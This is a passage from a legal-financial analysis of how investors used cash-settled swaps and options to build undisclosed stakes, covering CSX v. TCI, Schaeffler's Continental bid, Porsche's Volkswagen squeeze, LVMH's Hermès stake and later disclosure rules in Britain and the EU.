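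No contract obliged the banks to hedge by buying CSX shares, and there was no evidence that TCI had told them to. Amin testified that TCI could not assume they would. Kaplan did not believe him, because TCI would have had no reason to keep each bank's stake below 5 percent unless it expected the banks to buy shares.

The evidence on voting was much weaker. Credit Suisse appeared to have a policy of not voting its hedge shares in a contest if its swap client solicited the vote. Citigroup normally did not vote such shares but said it might. Deutsche Bank did not prohibit clients from trying to influence its vote. Kaplan was not persuaded that TCI had any understanding about votes with the seven banks other than Deutsche Bank.

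Kaplan called the question of whether TCI had an agreement with Deutsche Bank a close one, and he made no finding of a deal. CSX had set February 27, 2008 as the record date for its meeting, and unusually large numbers of its shares moved into the bank just before that date and out again just afterward. CSX argued that Deutsche Bank had lent its hedge shares to short sellers, recalled them so that it could vote for TCI's candidates, and then lent them out again. TCI replied that a dividend record date had fallen two days later and that the bank would naturally want the dividend. But when CSX postponed the meeting and chose a new record date, shares moved in a similar way with no sign of a new dividend date, which makes the dividend an unlikely explanation. The pattern suggests that the bank wanted to be able to vote, but it is weak evidence that the bank had promised its vote to anyone, particularly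 since Austin Friars had its own stake in CSX.

### Why he chose the anti-evasion rule

Kaplan thought there were "substantial reasons" to find that TCI was a beneficial owner of the hedge shares under the ordinary test in Rule 13d-3(a). The SEC had written in 1981 that the test depended on the ability to "control or influence" how a share is voted or sold. TCI could in practice make a bank buy CSX shares by opening a swap, and make it sell them by closing one. The possibility of settling the swaps by delivery of the shares also gave TCI leverage over CSX, even if TCI never asked for them.

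This reasoning is stronger for sales than for purchases. The rule refers to the power to dispose of a share or direct its disposal, which does not include causing someone to buy one. Closing a swap reliably led to a sale, but TCI could not choose the buyer or the price. Kaplan left the question undecided because paragraph (b) was enough to resolve the case, and he thought a court should decide only what it must.

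Nobody disputed that a swap was a contract, as paragraph (b) requires. Kaplan relied on TCI's own words and conduct to find that it had used its swaps as part of a scheme to evade reporting. Its chief financial officer had told the fund's board that one reason to use swaps was to buy without disclosure. In emails, TCI discussed keeping each bank under 5 percent. It admitted wanting to avoid the price rise that disclosure would bring, and it kept its own shares below the threshold until it was ready to file. Hohn testified that TCI never asked its lawyers whether it had to disclose the swaps, because it thought it knew the answer.

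TCI pointed out that it had told CSX about its position. Kaplan replied that the law protects the whole market, which did not necessarily know what CSX knew. He thought the partial disclosure had helped TCI by putting pressure on CSX's managers while other investors remained uninformed.

*New York District Court Finds Violations of SEC Disclosure Requirements* (2008), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, observes that Kaplan used largely the same facts for both paragraphs, and adds that he might have ruled differently without the evidence of deliberate avoidance. This makes the decision awkward, because two funds with identical swaps could have different legal duties if one of them had written careless emails. A rule about schemes has to consider intent, but Kaplan found only that avoiding disclosure was TCI's purpose "at least in major part," so a fund that also wanted cheap leverage would not know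 how much of a motive to avoid disclosure was too much.

### The SEC staff's letter and the industry's brief

Before ruling, Kaplan had asked the SEC whether TCI owned the hedge shares and what state of mind a scheme to evade requires. The Commission did not have time to take a position, so staff in its Division of Corporation Finance answered in a letter on June 4. M&Litigation Commentary's *CSX v. TCI* (2008) quotes long passages from it. The staff wrote that a standard cash-settled swap gives an investor no voting or investment power over a bank's hedge shares, even if the bank has business reasons to please its client, unless the bank and client have some arrangement or understanding.

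The staff also thought that the motive for choosing a swap was generally irrelevant. A scheme to evade required an intent to create a false appearance, for example that an investor did not own shares it owned. The staff allowed for unusual exceptions but concluded that someone who "does nothing more than enter into an equity swap" had not evaded the rules, according to Wachtell Lipton's *SEC Staff Advises that 13D Disclosure Requirements Do Not Extend to Total* (2008).

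Kaplan nevertheless read the letter as supporting him. An appearance of not owning shares can be false only if the investor does own them, in which case paragraph (a) already applies and paragraph (b) is redundant. He inferred that the staff must have meant a different false appearance, namely that nobody was accumulating a large position that might shift control of the company. TCI had created that impression.

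The point about redundancy is good, but Kaplan's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the rest of the letter. Any large swap position that an investor keeps quiet creates the same impression, and the staff had just written that merely entering into a swap is not evasion. Kaplan protected himself by adding that if the staff meant something else, he found it unpersuasive, and a court does not have to follow a staff opinion.

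The letter was still in dispute on appeal. CSX complained that the staff had invented a new standard and ignored the words "or effect" in the rule. A group of 25 former SEC officials and professors, including former chairman Arthur Levitt, argued that the letter actually supported CSX's side. M&A Litigation Commentary argued that the group had distorted the letter.

Hu and Black also took different sides. Hu signed a letter to the SEC arguing that events at CSX had undermined the integrity of the stock market. Black wrote that an investor must be free to choose swaps even if the only reason is to avoid the disclosure required for shares. They had argued in joint papers that the law should require disclosure of such positions, but they could still disagree about whether it already did.

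The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) and a securities trade group filed a brief, listed under ISDA's name as *CSX Corporation v The Children’s Investment Fund Management (UK) LLP* (2008). They argued, in Kaplan's summary, that the market had a settled expectation that equity swaps alone do not confer ownership. If he did find ownership, they wanted him to tie it to the unique facts of the case and leave any broader change to regulators. He answered that the law on this point was hardly settled, that few swap positions are large enough to reach 5 percent, and that Britain already required, without any obvious harm, disclosure of economic stakes above 1 percent in companies involved in takeovers.

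Wachtell Lipton, a law firm known for defending companies against takeovers, also preferred new rules to litigation. Its lawyers wanted those rules to cover swaps and warned that otherwise investors would no longer learn of rapid accumulations through the disclosure law.

### Why the funds kept their votes

Kaplan found that TCI and 3G had formed a group by February 13, 2007. They bought 6.4 percent of CSX after their joint filing was overdue. CSX asked him to bar them from voting those shares. He wrote that he would have done so if the law had allowed it.

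Two precedents prevented the judge from blocking TCI and 3G from voting their shares. In *Rondeau v. Mosinee Paper* (1975), an investor had bought more than 5 percent of a paper company and admitted filing late. The Supreme Court held that the company could not get an order blocking him from voting his shares without showing irreparable harm. The Second Circuit added in *Treadway v. Care* (1980) that the law protects shareholders' access to information, so the harm ends once they have it. It left a possible exception for an investor who had gained effective control before filing, but held that a 31 percent stake was not enough, and TCI and 3G together had less than 9 percent.

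Kaplan doubted that this matched commercial reality, since Hohn had threatened to make life difficult for the chief executive even with only a minority of the board seats. He also pointed out that the late filing may have changed who was voting. Shareholders who were happy with the managers might have been outnumbered by people who had bought while the market was uninformed, and a later filing could not undo that. He settled for an order against future violations and left any penalties to the SEC and the Justice Department.

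The meeting went ahead on June 25, and the funds won four of the five seats they had contested. In September the Second Circuit upheld the district judge's refusal to block the votes. Blank Rome's *U.S. Appeals Court Upholds CSX Corp. Decision* described the ruling as a summary order with an opinion to follow. In its 2011 opinion, the court relied on the six months between the Schedule 13D and the meeting, which had given shareholders time to consider the information. Canceling the votes might also have harmed the shareholders who had sided with the funds after learning the facts. The judges did not decide what a court could do if an investor filed too late for an informed vote.

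This reasoning accounts for people who still owned shares in June 2008, but not for those who had sold to the funds in early 2007, perhaps for less than they would have accepted had they known who was buying. Manuel Cohen had used the example of such a seller to explain to Congress why the law was needed, yet courts do not count past sellers' losses when a company asks for an injunction. Unless the SEC acts, a fund that files late but well before the next meeting can therefore keep and vote the shares it bought cheaply.

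### The 2011 appeal

The Second Circuit heard the case in August 2008 and took almost three years to decide it. Its three judges disagreed on when a swap investor owns a bank's hedge shares, so they ruled only on the shares that TCI and 3G had bought outright.

Kaplan had found a group "with respect to CSX securities" and had described the funds' activities as concerted. The appeals judges considered this too general and sent the case back for him to decide whether the funds had formed a group for one of the purposes listed in the law and, if so, by what date. They also canceled his order against future violations, which he had based largely on the swaps. He could reconsider whether to issue one if he found a violation based on the shares alone.

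The appeals court noted that CSX's quarterly report had made TCI's ambitions public two days before a group filing would have been due, which weighed against a broad injunction. But it also said a judge could reasonably expect people who had testified falsely about their trading to break the securities laws again, which weighed in favor of one.

Winter agreed with the result but went further, calling the finding of a group by February 2007 clearly erroneous. He saw a long business relationship and two occasions on which 3G had bought shares after speaking to TCI. In February TCI was recommending CSX to several funds, not buying shares itself, and he did not think acting on a recommendation amounted to an agreement. His criticism is persuasive for February but less so for the autumn, when both funds began looking for board candidates at almost the same time.

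### Winter's argument from an older law

Winter began with the term "beneficial owner," which Congress had already used in 1934 in Section 16 of the Securities Exchange Act. Section 16 requires a company's directors, its officers and anyone who beneficially owns more than 10 percent of its shares to hand over any profit they make by buying and selling the shares within six months. In 1991 the SEC adopted the Section 13(d) test for deciding who is a 10 percent owner under Section 16. Winter reasoned that the term should mean the same in both sections, and that court decisions under Section 16 should therefore guide the interpretation of Section 13(d).

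Courts apply Section 16 mechanically, and an investor may arrange a trade to avoid liability as long as the statute permits the method. In the leading case, *Reliance Electric v. Emerson Electric* (1972), Emerson owned 13.2 percent of a company and wanted to sell within six months of buying. It first sold enough shares to reduce its holding to 9.96 percent, then sold the rest. Although Emerson had planned both sales together to avoid liability, the Supreme Court let it keep the profit on the second sale because it was no longer a 10 percent owner by then.

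Winter applied this to disclosure. An investor who wants control can buy 4.9 percent of a company and stop there purely to avoid filing. The investor can also line up loans and ask other large shareholders whether they might sell. Under the deadline of the time, the investor could then pass 5 percent and keep buying for ten days before having to disclose. All of this is lawful and deliberate. Because almost every investor would prefer not to file, Winter thought a transaction's legality had to depend on what the investor actually obtains, not on the wish to avoid filing.

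In his view, a cash-settled swap did not provide control, because TCI could predict what the banks would do with CSX shares but could not direct them. Similarly, the author of a popular stock-tip column causes readers to buy and sell shares, but nobody regards the author as the owner of those shares.

Winter read paragraph (b) to apply only if the arrangement gives the investor something substantially equivalent to the control rights of ownership, or ensures that the investor will receive the shares on request. He gave the example of an investor who pays someone else to buy shares and hold them, at no risk to the holder, until the investor asks for them. This also answered the argument about redundancy, because an anti-evasion rule exists to catch unforeseen loopholes and may never apply if there are none.

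Winter also did not consider swaps unforeseen. Congress had restricted the SEC's authority over them in 2000. In 2010 it gave the agency power to count them by rule, but the SEC readopted its old definition. Winter saw no reason for a court to go further than the regulator.

The comparison with Section 16 is the weakest part of Winter's argument. The 1991 rule brings the Section 13(d) definition into Section 16, and he acknowledged in a footnote that it does not explicitly do the reverse. When the SEC first adopted Rule 13d-3 in 1977, it said the two sections had different purposes. More importantly, the Court in *Reliance Electric* was interpreting a statute, not a rule against any "plan or scheme to evade," so its holding that intent did not matter does not settle whether intent matters under such a rule.

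Winter is more convincing when he argues that "evading" must mean more than "avoiding", because otherwise it would be illegal to stop at 4.9 percent. But unlike an investor who stops there, TCI could still profit from further shares and gave up only the votes.

### The votes TCI could not count on

The two judges disagreed most about how much the swaps helped TCI in a proxy contest. In March 2008 CSX had about 403 million shares, judging by the percentages in the funds' proxy statement. The funds owned 35.1 million of them, or 8.7 percent, and Deutsche Bank held another 28.4 million, or 7 percent, as a hedge. With the bank's support, the funds would have had almost 16 percent of the votes before persuading anyone else. If the bank had backed CSX's managers instead, the margin between the two sides would have shifted by 56.8 million votes, or about 14 percent of the company, more than the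 funds' entire holding.

TCI could not control how the banks would vote their hedge shares. Hohn said only that he and Amin had "speculated" that Austin Friars might be helpful, and Citigroup's 18 million shares would probably not be voted at all. Moving the swaps also meant giving up a safer option at Credit Suisse, where TCI could apparently have kept the hedge shares out of the contest just by asking for the bank's vote. TCI left Credit Suisse with swaps on 1,000 shares and chose another bank whose support it could only hope for.

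Winter's best evidence is that TCI bought 17.6 million shares as a fight approached, which it would not have needed to do if its swaps had already given it control of the votes. But he also wrote that swaps are of little value to a fund once it needs a proxy fight, which does not fit TCI's behavior. TCI kept swaps on about 11 percent of CSX throughout the contest. It could have kept them simply for the profit, but it also moved most of them between banks, partly to improve its chances in the vote.

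The trading records leave little doubt that Kaplan was right about what the banks would do with their shares when a swap opened or closed. Winter was right that being able to predict a bank's behavior is different from having power over it, and New Zealand's Court of Appeal had made the same distinction in Perry's case. But Winter's answer does not solve the problem of secrecy, since for most of 2007 people sold CSX shares without knowing the size of TCI's stake or its plans. He accepted that the statute leaves such gaps and thought closing them was up to Congress and the SEC.

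Even in his view, an understanding with a bank about its hedge shares would make the investor an owner of them, so an investor has good reason never to discuss votes with its bank. Hohn was already similarly careful with other hedge funds, and said he often began conversations by telling them that they were not a group.

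## Hidden stakes in Continental, Volkswagen and Hermès

The Children's Investment Fund was a financial investor that wanted CSX run differently. In three European cases, the investor was a company from the same industry as its target. Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and engine parts, wanted a controlling stake in the tire and car-parts maker Continental, and Porsche wanted to run Volkswagen. LVMH, the French luxury group, denied wanting control of Hermès but became its largest shareholder outside the founding family. All three used cash-settled contracts, which did not count toward disclosure thresholds in Germany or France at the time.

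| Target | Shares | Cash-settled derivatives | Combined | Dealers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental, summer 2008 | about 8% | about 28% | about 36% | Merrill Lynch |
| Volkswagen (voting shares), October 2008 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 74.1% | Maple Bank and possibly others |
| Hermès, 2008–2010 | 4.9% | 12.4% | 17.3% | Nexgen, Société Générale, Crédit Agricole |

### Schaeffler and Continental

Schaeffler entered into a total return swap on Continental shares with Merrill Lynch International on March 17, 2008, according to a notice reproduced in MLex's *Company Statement* (2008). A paper of the Bundestag (2008), the German parliament, describes swaps on blocks of less than 3 percent each, reportedly adding up to 28 percent. Germany's lowest disclosure threshold was 3 percent, so no block had to be reported on its own, and a 28 percent position required at least ten blocks. With its other holdings,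 Schaeffler had potential access to about 36 percent of Continental.

The position became public with Schaeffler's €11.3 billion takeover bid, whose offer document described the swap. Continental's managers complained to BaFin, the German financial regulator, and commissioned an opinion from the law professor Mathias Habersack. He found "a clear infringement" of the notification rules, according to Tyrepress' *Professor* (2008).

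Schaeffler's chief executive, Jürgen Geissinger, replied that the swaps gave his company no claim to the shares and therefore no access to them. According to a report in the motoring archive Zwischengas, he called them normal market agreements that the law did not require anyone to disclose.

Geissinger was right that Schaeffler had no claim to the shares, but his statement that it had no access to them is harder to accept. When the swap ended, Merrill Lynch and anyone who had taken on part of its hedge would want to sell, and Schaeffler had a public offer open to every shareholder at a fixed price. They could sell to Schaeffler through that offer without having promised to do so.

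BaFin decided on August 21, 2008, that Schaeffler had not broken the disclosure rules. Zetzsche (2009), in *Hidden Ownership in Europe*, disagreed, but most German legal writers thought the law did not cover a properly designed cash-settled swap. Even some who suspected a breach believed BaFin could only impose fines, not stop the bid.

The two companies had settled their dispute in an agreement signed the day before. Schaeffler would pay €75 a share and limit its holding to 49.99 percent, as PresseBox's *Payout of Continental shareholders by Schaeffler KG within eight bank working days* reported. Schaeffler ended the swap on the day of BaFin's decision, while shareholders could still accept the offer.

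An interim count published by the derivatives exchange Eurex (2008) showed that shareholders had tendered 40.26 percent of Continental. Schaeffler already had 8.06 percent, so it could expect 48.32 percent, with almost three weeks possibly left in the extended offer. The count does not identify the sellers, but shares held to hedge a 28 percent swap would account for more than two-thirds of those tendered, and it is hard to see who other than Schaeffler would have wanted them once the swap ended.

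Continental had about 162 million shares, and a buyer of actual shares would have had to disclose the stake before reaching 5 million. The swap gave Schaeffler exposure to about 45 million more, worth €3.4 billion at the offer price, before it told the market.

Judge Winter's objection in the CSX case, that a dealer can sell its hedge shares to anyone, applies here too. A rival could have offered more than €75, but it would have had only weeks to prepare a bid for a large company, against a bidder that had been preparing since at least March.

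### Porsche and Volkswagen

Porsche had been buying Volkswagen shares for several years. On September 16, 2008, it disclosed that it held 35.14 percent of the ordinary shares, which carry the votes. German law required notice only at set thresholds, the next of which was 50 percent, so Porsche could buy many more shares without disclosing them.

On Sunday, October 26, 2008, Porsche SE published *Porsche heads for domination agreement*. The company now held 42.6 percent of Volkswagen's shares and cash-settled options on another 31.5 percent. It wanted to reach 75 percent in 2009 and then conclude a domination agreement, a German contract that lets a parent company give binding instructions to its subsidiary's managers. The market had known about less than half of the combined 74.1 percent.

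German regulations did not require Porsche to disclose its cash-settled options, as *Risk* magazine's website noted in *Porsche makes a further €6.84bn on VW options*. Porsche said it made the announcement because it had discovered far more short positions in Volkswagen than it expected and wanted to let short sellers close their positions "without rush."

#### What the options did

Each option paid Porsche the amount by which Volkswagen's share price exceeded a fixed strike price. Porsche said it would buy the shares on the market. With a strike price of €100 and a share price of €200, Porsche would receive €100 from the dealer and pay €200 for a share, a net cost of €100 plus the price of the option. At a share price of €300, it would receive €200 and the net cost would be the same. The options therefore fixed the cost of a future stake without giving Porsche a right to any shares.

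The dealers included Maple Bank, the German subsidiary of a Canadian firm. Any hedge shares the dealers held were off the market. The German state of Lower Saxony owned another 20.1 percent and was not a likely seller. Investors could work out how many shares were left to trade:

before the announcement: 100 − 35.14 − 20.1 = 44.8 percent

after the announcement: 100 − 42.6 − 31.5 − 20.1 = 5.8 percent

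The second figure appears in *German regulator investigates Volkswagen shares manipulation*, another article on the same website. It is an estimate because it assumes a delta of 1 and that dealers hedged only with shares and would keep them, so more shares may have been available. But some of the 5.8 percent will have belonged to investors who did not intend to sell.

#### The squeeze

If short sellers had sold more shares than were left to trade, some could not buy back what they had borrowed unless Porsche, Lower Saxony or a dealer sold. Volkswagen shares had closed at €211 on Friday. On Tuesday they rose above €1,005, briefly making Volkswagen the world's most valuable listed company. *Market efficiency and limits to arbitrage*, a study of the episode, argues that Porsche's largely unexpected press release caused the rise.

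In *Short Sellers Responsible for Extreme Price Movements in Volkswagen Ordinary Shares* (2008), Porsche SE said that short sellers had driven up the price by buying shares to meet their delivery obligations. The two explanations are compatible, since the short sellers rushed to buy because of what they had just read.

In the same statement, Porsche offered to settle hedging transactions on up to 5 percent of Volkswagen's ordinary shares. As in the Continental case, closing the contracts would free the dealers to sell their hedge shares. This time the client did not want the shares, so the dealers could sell them to the short sellers, which could nearly double the number available. Any relief for the short sellers therefore depended on Porsche, whose options had helped to trap them. Porsche would collect its gains on the options in cash, at a price the squeeze had inflated.

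Porsche called the options a hedge for its planned purchases, while some commentators thought they were partly speculation. The options earned Porsche €6.83 billion in the 2007/08 business year, most of the group's total profit of €8.6 billion, and another €6.84 billion afterward.

A month after the squeeze, Porsche's chief executive, Wendelin Wiedeking, said that the company would not reach a majority that year. He told reporters that buying at inflated prices would mean write-offs, according to DW. This is a strange concern, since Porsche's options were supposed to protect it against high prices, but accounting may explain it. Porsche would have booked the option gain as profit and recorded the shares at the high price it paid, so a later fall would have appeared as a loss, even though the earlier gain roughly offset it. Still, Porsche would have had less reason to wait if the options had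 made it indifferent to the price.

#### The court cases

BaFin began examining trading in Volkswagen shares. Prosecutors later charged Wiedeking and his finance chief, Holger Härter, with market manipulation, and a Stuttgart court acquitted both men in 2016.

Investors who had lost money sued Porsche for damages in courts in London, New York and several German cities, according to Dispute Resolution Germany. They mainly argued that the company had misled them about its plans. An appeal court in Stuttgart dismissed one claim for about €1.2 billion, according to Porsche SE's *Higher Regional Court of Stuttgart dismisses action for billions* (2015). Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, rejected a hedge fund appeal the next year, according to Macau Daily Times' *Porsche wins German top court ruling in funds case* (2016).

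The largest group of claims went to the Higher Regional Court in Celle. In September 2022 the court found that Porsche's 2008 statements about its growing stake had been accurate, Porsche SE reported. The Federal Court of Justice rejected the investors' appeal on September 30, 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Musterverfahren zu VW-Übernahme* (2026). The claims came to €5.4 billion. According to the summary in Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Missglückte VW-Übernahme*, the investors are responsible for their own failed speculation.

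These rulings took eighteen years and settled whether Porsche had told the truth, but they barely address whether investors should have been able to see the options earlier. If the options had counted toward the disclosure thresholds, Porsche would have had to file when its shares and options together passed 50 percent. That filing would have warned short sellers while more shares were still available. The secrecy also hurt different people than in the CSX case. Shareholders who sold Volkswagen too early missed a gain, but the heavy losses fell on short sellers.

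Porsche never got its domination agreement. Even a 75 percent stake might not have been enough, because a German law, the Volkswagen Act, let Lower Saxony block major decisions with its 20.1 percent. Volkswagen instead bought Porsche's car-making business and owned all of it by 2012.

### LVMH's swaps on Hermès

The best evidence of how such a position works from the inside comes from the French market regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), whose investigators questioned LVMH and its banks. The AMF published the findings in its *Décision de la Commission des sanctions à l’égard de la société LVMH* (2013).

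In 2001 and 2002, LVMH used subsidiaries in Luxembourg and Delaware to buy 4.9 percent of Hermès, just under the French disclosure threshold of 5 percent. In 2008 it added swaps with three banks through the Luxembourg subsidiary and another in Hong Kong. All the contracts provided for cash settlement.

| Bank | Shares covered | Percentage of Hermès | Contracts due to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexgen | 5.0 million | 4.8% | January and May 2011 |
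| Société Générale | 4.8 million | 4.6% | April 2011 |
| Crédit Agricole | 3.2 million | 3.0% | June 2012 and June 2014 |

No bank reached 5 percent, so none had to report its hedge. The banks told the AMF or LVMH that they themselves had wanted to stay below that level. The AMF did not dispute this, but observed that splitting the position among the banks had let LVMH keep the whole operation secret.

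Hermès shares were hard to buy because the founding family owned nearly three-quarters of them, so LVMH helped its banks find sellers. A Geneva lawyer told LVMH about shareholders who might sell, and LVMH told the banks, which bought blocks of shares off the exchange. A man with discretionary authority over one family shareholder's accounts ordered the sale of most of these shares. The banks acquired about 7 percent of Hermès this way. The AMF called it unusual for the buyer of a swap to identify most of the shares for the hedge.

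In Rubicon, Perry had supplied the banks' hedge from its own stake. Anyone who can find a willing seller can use LVMH's method, and the seller won't know who is behind the purchase unless told.

LVMH also divided its Hermès shares between two lines of its balance sheet and put most of them under "other non-current assets." Its 2009 report described just over €1 billion of equity derivatives as if they covered several companies, although all of them referred to Hermès. LVMH and a subsidiary had guaranteed €1.48 billion to the three banks, more than the notional amount of the swaps, but LVMH disclosed guarantees of only €107 million in the notes to its 2008 accounts. In December 2008, Hermès canceled some of its own shares, which would have lifted LVMH's holding above 5 percent, but LVMH sold 84,284 shares that month and stayed below the threshold.

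### How a cash contract became a delivery of shares

LVMH had no right to demand shares from the banks, but it had made sure that nothing would prevent them from selling to it. Crédit Agricole's 2008 draft contract barred the bank from selling its hedge shares off the exchange to LVMH's subsidiary when the swap ended. LVMH's legal director had the clause removed. He told investigators that he had not wanted to restrict the company's freedom.

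The Nexgen and Société Générale swaps were all due to expire within four months in early 2011, which would have left the two banks with 9.8 million Hermès shares to sell. Selling on the exchange would probably have lowered the price and reduced LVMH's own gain, while a competitor might have bought the shares if the banks sold them in blocks. The AMF concluded that LVMH had created this problem itself and that the only solution was to take the shares.

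In June 2010 an LVMH executive asked all three banks whether they would hand over the shares. Société Générale's compliance department had no objection, and a manager at Nexgen agreed orally on June 21. Crédit Agricole refused. One of its internal legal notes warned that people might later think the bank had helped a client avoid disclosure while acquiring a large stake. The note quoted a legal author's remark that nothing forbids the two sides from switching to delivery partway through, but that doing so reveals the contract's real purpose.

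LVMH's advisers spent the summer and autumn considering what to do with its Hermès swaps. The bank Rothschild proposed a stake of 18 to 25 percent, and Lazard compared the ways of ending the swaps and recommended taking delivery of the shares. On October 21 the board heard that closing the swaps would yield a theoretical gain of more than €1 billion. It also heard that if LVMH kept them, accounting rules would require it to name Hermès in its next annual accounts, so the position would soon become public anyway. The directors voted unanimously for delivery. LVMH and the two banks that were party to the swaps amended the contracts that day, and LVMH received the shares the next day.

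It may seem that delivery gave LVMH a bargain. It paid about €842 million for 9.8 million shares that were worth about €1.8 billion on the market. But it had already earned the difference through the swaps. For *N* shares with a reference price *R* in the contract and a market price *P* at the end:

cash settlement, then purchase: *N* × *P* − *N* × (*P* − *R*) = *N* × *R*

delivery: *N* × *R*

LVMH pays the same amount regardless of the market price. With Société Générale, it paid €417.5 million for 4.8 million shares, at a reference price of €86.98 each.

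The main advantages of settling the swaps in shares were speed and certainty. If LVMH had taken cash and bought shares on the exchange, it would have crossed 5 percent almost at once and had to disclose its stake while it still needed millions of shares. The price would have risen, with no swap left to compensate, and other buyers could have joined in. Winter's argument that a swap investor must compete with other buyers for the hedge shares depends on the dealer selling them on the open market. LVMH's banks delivered the shares directly to LVMH, so nobody else could bid for them, and its stake rose from 4.9 percent to 14.2 percent without a public trade.

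Crédit Agricole eventually agreed to deliver shares too, on the condition that LVMH first disclose its stake to the market. LVMH did so on Saturday, October 23, and the bank amended its contract the next day, which gave LVMH the last 3 percent and brought its stake to 17.1 percent.

### The French decision and the settlement

LVMH defended the swaps as a financial investment made when Hermès shares were cheap. It said the questions to the banks in June 2010 had been exploratory and did not commit the company, and that it had nothing to announce until the board decided in October. The AMF found it implausible that an employee had approached three banks about a billion-euro position without telling his superiors.

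The AMF relied on two broader duties in its regulations and did not find that LVMH had broken the threshold rules. One duty requires listed companies to give the public accurate information, and LVMH had breached it by concealing that its derivatives were concentrated in one company. The other requires anyone preparing a transaction that could significantly affect a share price to announce it as soon as possible. The AMF held that this duty applied from June 21, 2010, when LVMH knew that it could get the shares from two of the banks whenever it chose.

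LVMH argued that the stake had no significant effect on prices. Hermès shares rose 15 percent on the Monday after the announcement, but within two days they were slightly below where they had started. The regulator attributed the fall to the hostile statements the two companies had exchanged. That is plausible, and under the rule a transaction only has to be likely to affect the price. Still, based on these figures, people who sold to the banks in 2008 seem to have lost far more from the later rise in Hermès's value than from not knowing about LVMH.

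The AMF was cautious about whether the swaps had been a disguised purchase from the beginning. It saw the 2008 contracts as showing a constant concern to keep ownership possible and, at the very least, ambivalence about LVMH's aims, but it based its finding on what happened in June 2010. This resembles the exception that Winter allowed for a dealer that agrees in advance to sell its hedge shares to the investor. It also means that an investor with identical swaps that waited until the last day to ask its banks might have escaped the more serious of the two charges.

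In June 2013 the AMF fined LVMH €8 million. The fine was a record, according to IndustryWeek, but it was less than the €10 million the AMF's investigators had sought and less than 1 percent of the gain LVMH's directors had discussed. Reuters' *LVMH fined 8 million euros over Hermes stake-building* reported that LVMH planned to appeal, but the company later decided not to. LVMH's *Hermès*, a statement on that decision, emphasized that the regulator had confirmed the company never broke the threshold rules, traded on inside information or manipulated the market. It described the dispute as essentially about whether LVMH should have spoken in June or in October.

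The shares did not give LVMH control of Hermès, which is a partnership limited by shares. In this French form, a managing partner runs the company, and the Hermès family owns that partner. In December 2010 the family announced a holding company that would lock up more than half of the shares. The AMF said that a shareholder of LVMH's size who had bought openly would normally have obtained seats on the supervisory board, so buying secretly may have left LVMH with less influence.

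LVMH kept buying, and by 2014 it had 23.18 percent of Hermès's shares and 16.56 percent of the votes. Hermès had sued, and the president of the Paris commercial court proposed a conciliation. Under the agreement LVMH (2014) announced that September, the group gave all its Hermès shares to its own shareholders. At the October price in LVMH's *Exceptional distribution in kind of shares of Hermès International* (2014), the shares were worth €5.7 billion. LVMH, its parent company Dior and the holding company of its chairman, Bernard Arnault, promised not to buy any more Hermès shares for five years. As LVMH's main shareholder, Arnault's holding company received about 8.5 percent of Hermès through the distribution.

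The origin of some Hermès shares is still in dispute. Nicolas Puech, an heir to the company, says he lost a stake of about 6 percent through the dealings of his late wealth manager, Éric Freymond. He is suing Arnault and others for €14 billion (Sgourdou, 2026, *Hermès*). LVMH denies ever trying to acquire his shares, but according to Vesti.ru (2026), Reuters has seen documents showing that LVMH signed an agreement with Freymond in 2002 to buy them. The AMF did not name the family member whose shares went to the banks in 2008. In July 2026 a French investigating judge heard LVMH's former finance chief, Jean-Jacques Guiony, as a witness. *Han ärvde 6 procent av Hermès* (Colliander, 2026), citing *Le Monde*, reports that he described the group's purchases of Hermès shares as purely defensive. LVMH had told the AMF that its swaps were a financial investment.

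## Rules that count cash-settled derivatives: Britain, the European Union and Australia

In the Perry, CSX and Hermès cases, courts and regulators had to decide what understanding an investor had with its banks, or why the investor had chosen swaps. Britain, the European Union and Australia now avoid most of these questions by requiring investors to report their economic exposure. An investor must add its cash-settled derivatives to its shares and file when the total passes a threshold, whatever its intentions. Britain introduced such a rule in 2009 and the EU in 2013. Australia relied on guidance from its takeover tribunal until December 4, 2026, when a statute took effect.

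### Britain's rule on contracts for difference

Investors in British companies often used contracts for difference (CfDs), which work much like cash-settled total return swaps. Under the old rules, an investor had to report a CfD only if it gave a right to acquire the shares or access to the votes on the shares the dealer held as a hedge, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New UK Financial Services Authority regime for disclosure of contracts for difference*. Only the separate 1 percent rule for companies under offer covered CfDs more generally.

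In November 2007 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, began a review. According to the trade publication Hedgeweek, the FSA was looking for three possible market failures: share prices that left out relevant information, a distorted market for takeovers, and reduced confidence in the market. The FSA's *Disclosure of Contracts for Difference* (2007) drew on a literature review, a study of existing shareholder notifications, a survey of leading banks and other market participants, and data on CfD trading during takeover bids.

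According to *FSA to order CFD disclosure*, an article on *Risk* magazine's website, the FSA offered three options: leave the rules alone, require disclosure at 3 percent but exempt holders who ruled out using their contracts to get votes or shares, or require disclosure of large positions in general. The blog Corporate Law and Governance (2008) reported that the FSA chose general disclosure in July 2008, with changes to the threshold and to how investors added up their holdings, and an exemption for dealers.

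The exemption for holders who ruled out seeking votes or shares would have cost ordinary funds less, but a fund could honestly say that it had no plan to acquire the shares and then change its mind two years later, when it already held the position.

By October 2008 the FSA was citing concerns about voting rights and corporate influence to justify the rule, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Publishes Contracts For Difference Feedback Statement* (2008). The Association of Corporate Treasurers (ACT) had thought the effect on prices equally important. It gave the example of the retail tycoon Philip Green building a large CfD stake in a retail group, which it expected to affect the share price even though CfDs carry no votes. The two concerns overlap, since investors would care about Green's stake mainly because they would expect him to use it to influence the company.

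The rule took effect on June 1, 2009, three months earlier than planned (WiredGov, *New Contracts for Difference disclosure regime to take effect in June*, 2009). Investors had to add their shares and contracts for difference (CfDs) together and disclose a total above 3 percent. Someone with 2 percent in shares and 1.5 percent in CfDs therefore had to file, although neither holding alone reached the threshold.

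The FSA exempted dealers acting as intermediaries for clients because these dealers can become long parties themselves. A dealer that hedges one client's swap with a second swap, as SunTrust did in the Sears Canada case, has a large reportable exposure but almost no net interest in the share price.

### The European directive and delta

The European Union's *Directive 2013/50/EU* (2013) made a similar change to the Transparency Directive, the EU's law on disclosing large holdings in listed companies. It covers instruments that give a right to acquire shares and instruments with a "similar economic effect," whether they settle in shares or in cash. These include options, futures, swaps, CfDs and any other contract with similar effects, so renaming a contract does not avoid disclosure. The directive's lowest threshold is 5 percent, but member countries may set a lower one, as Germany does.

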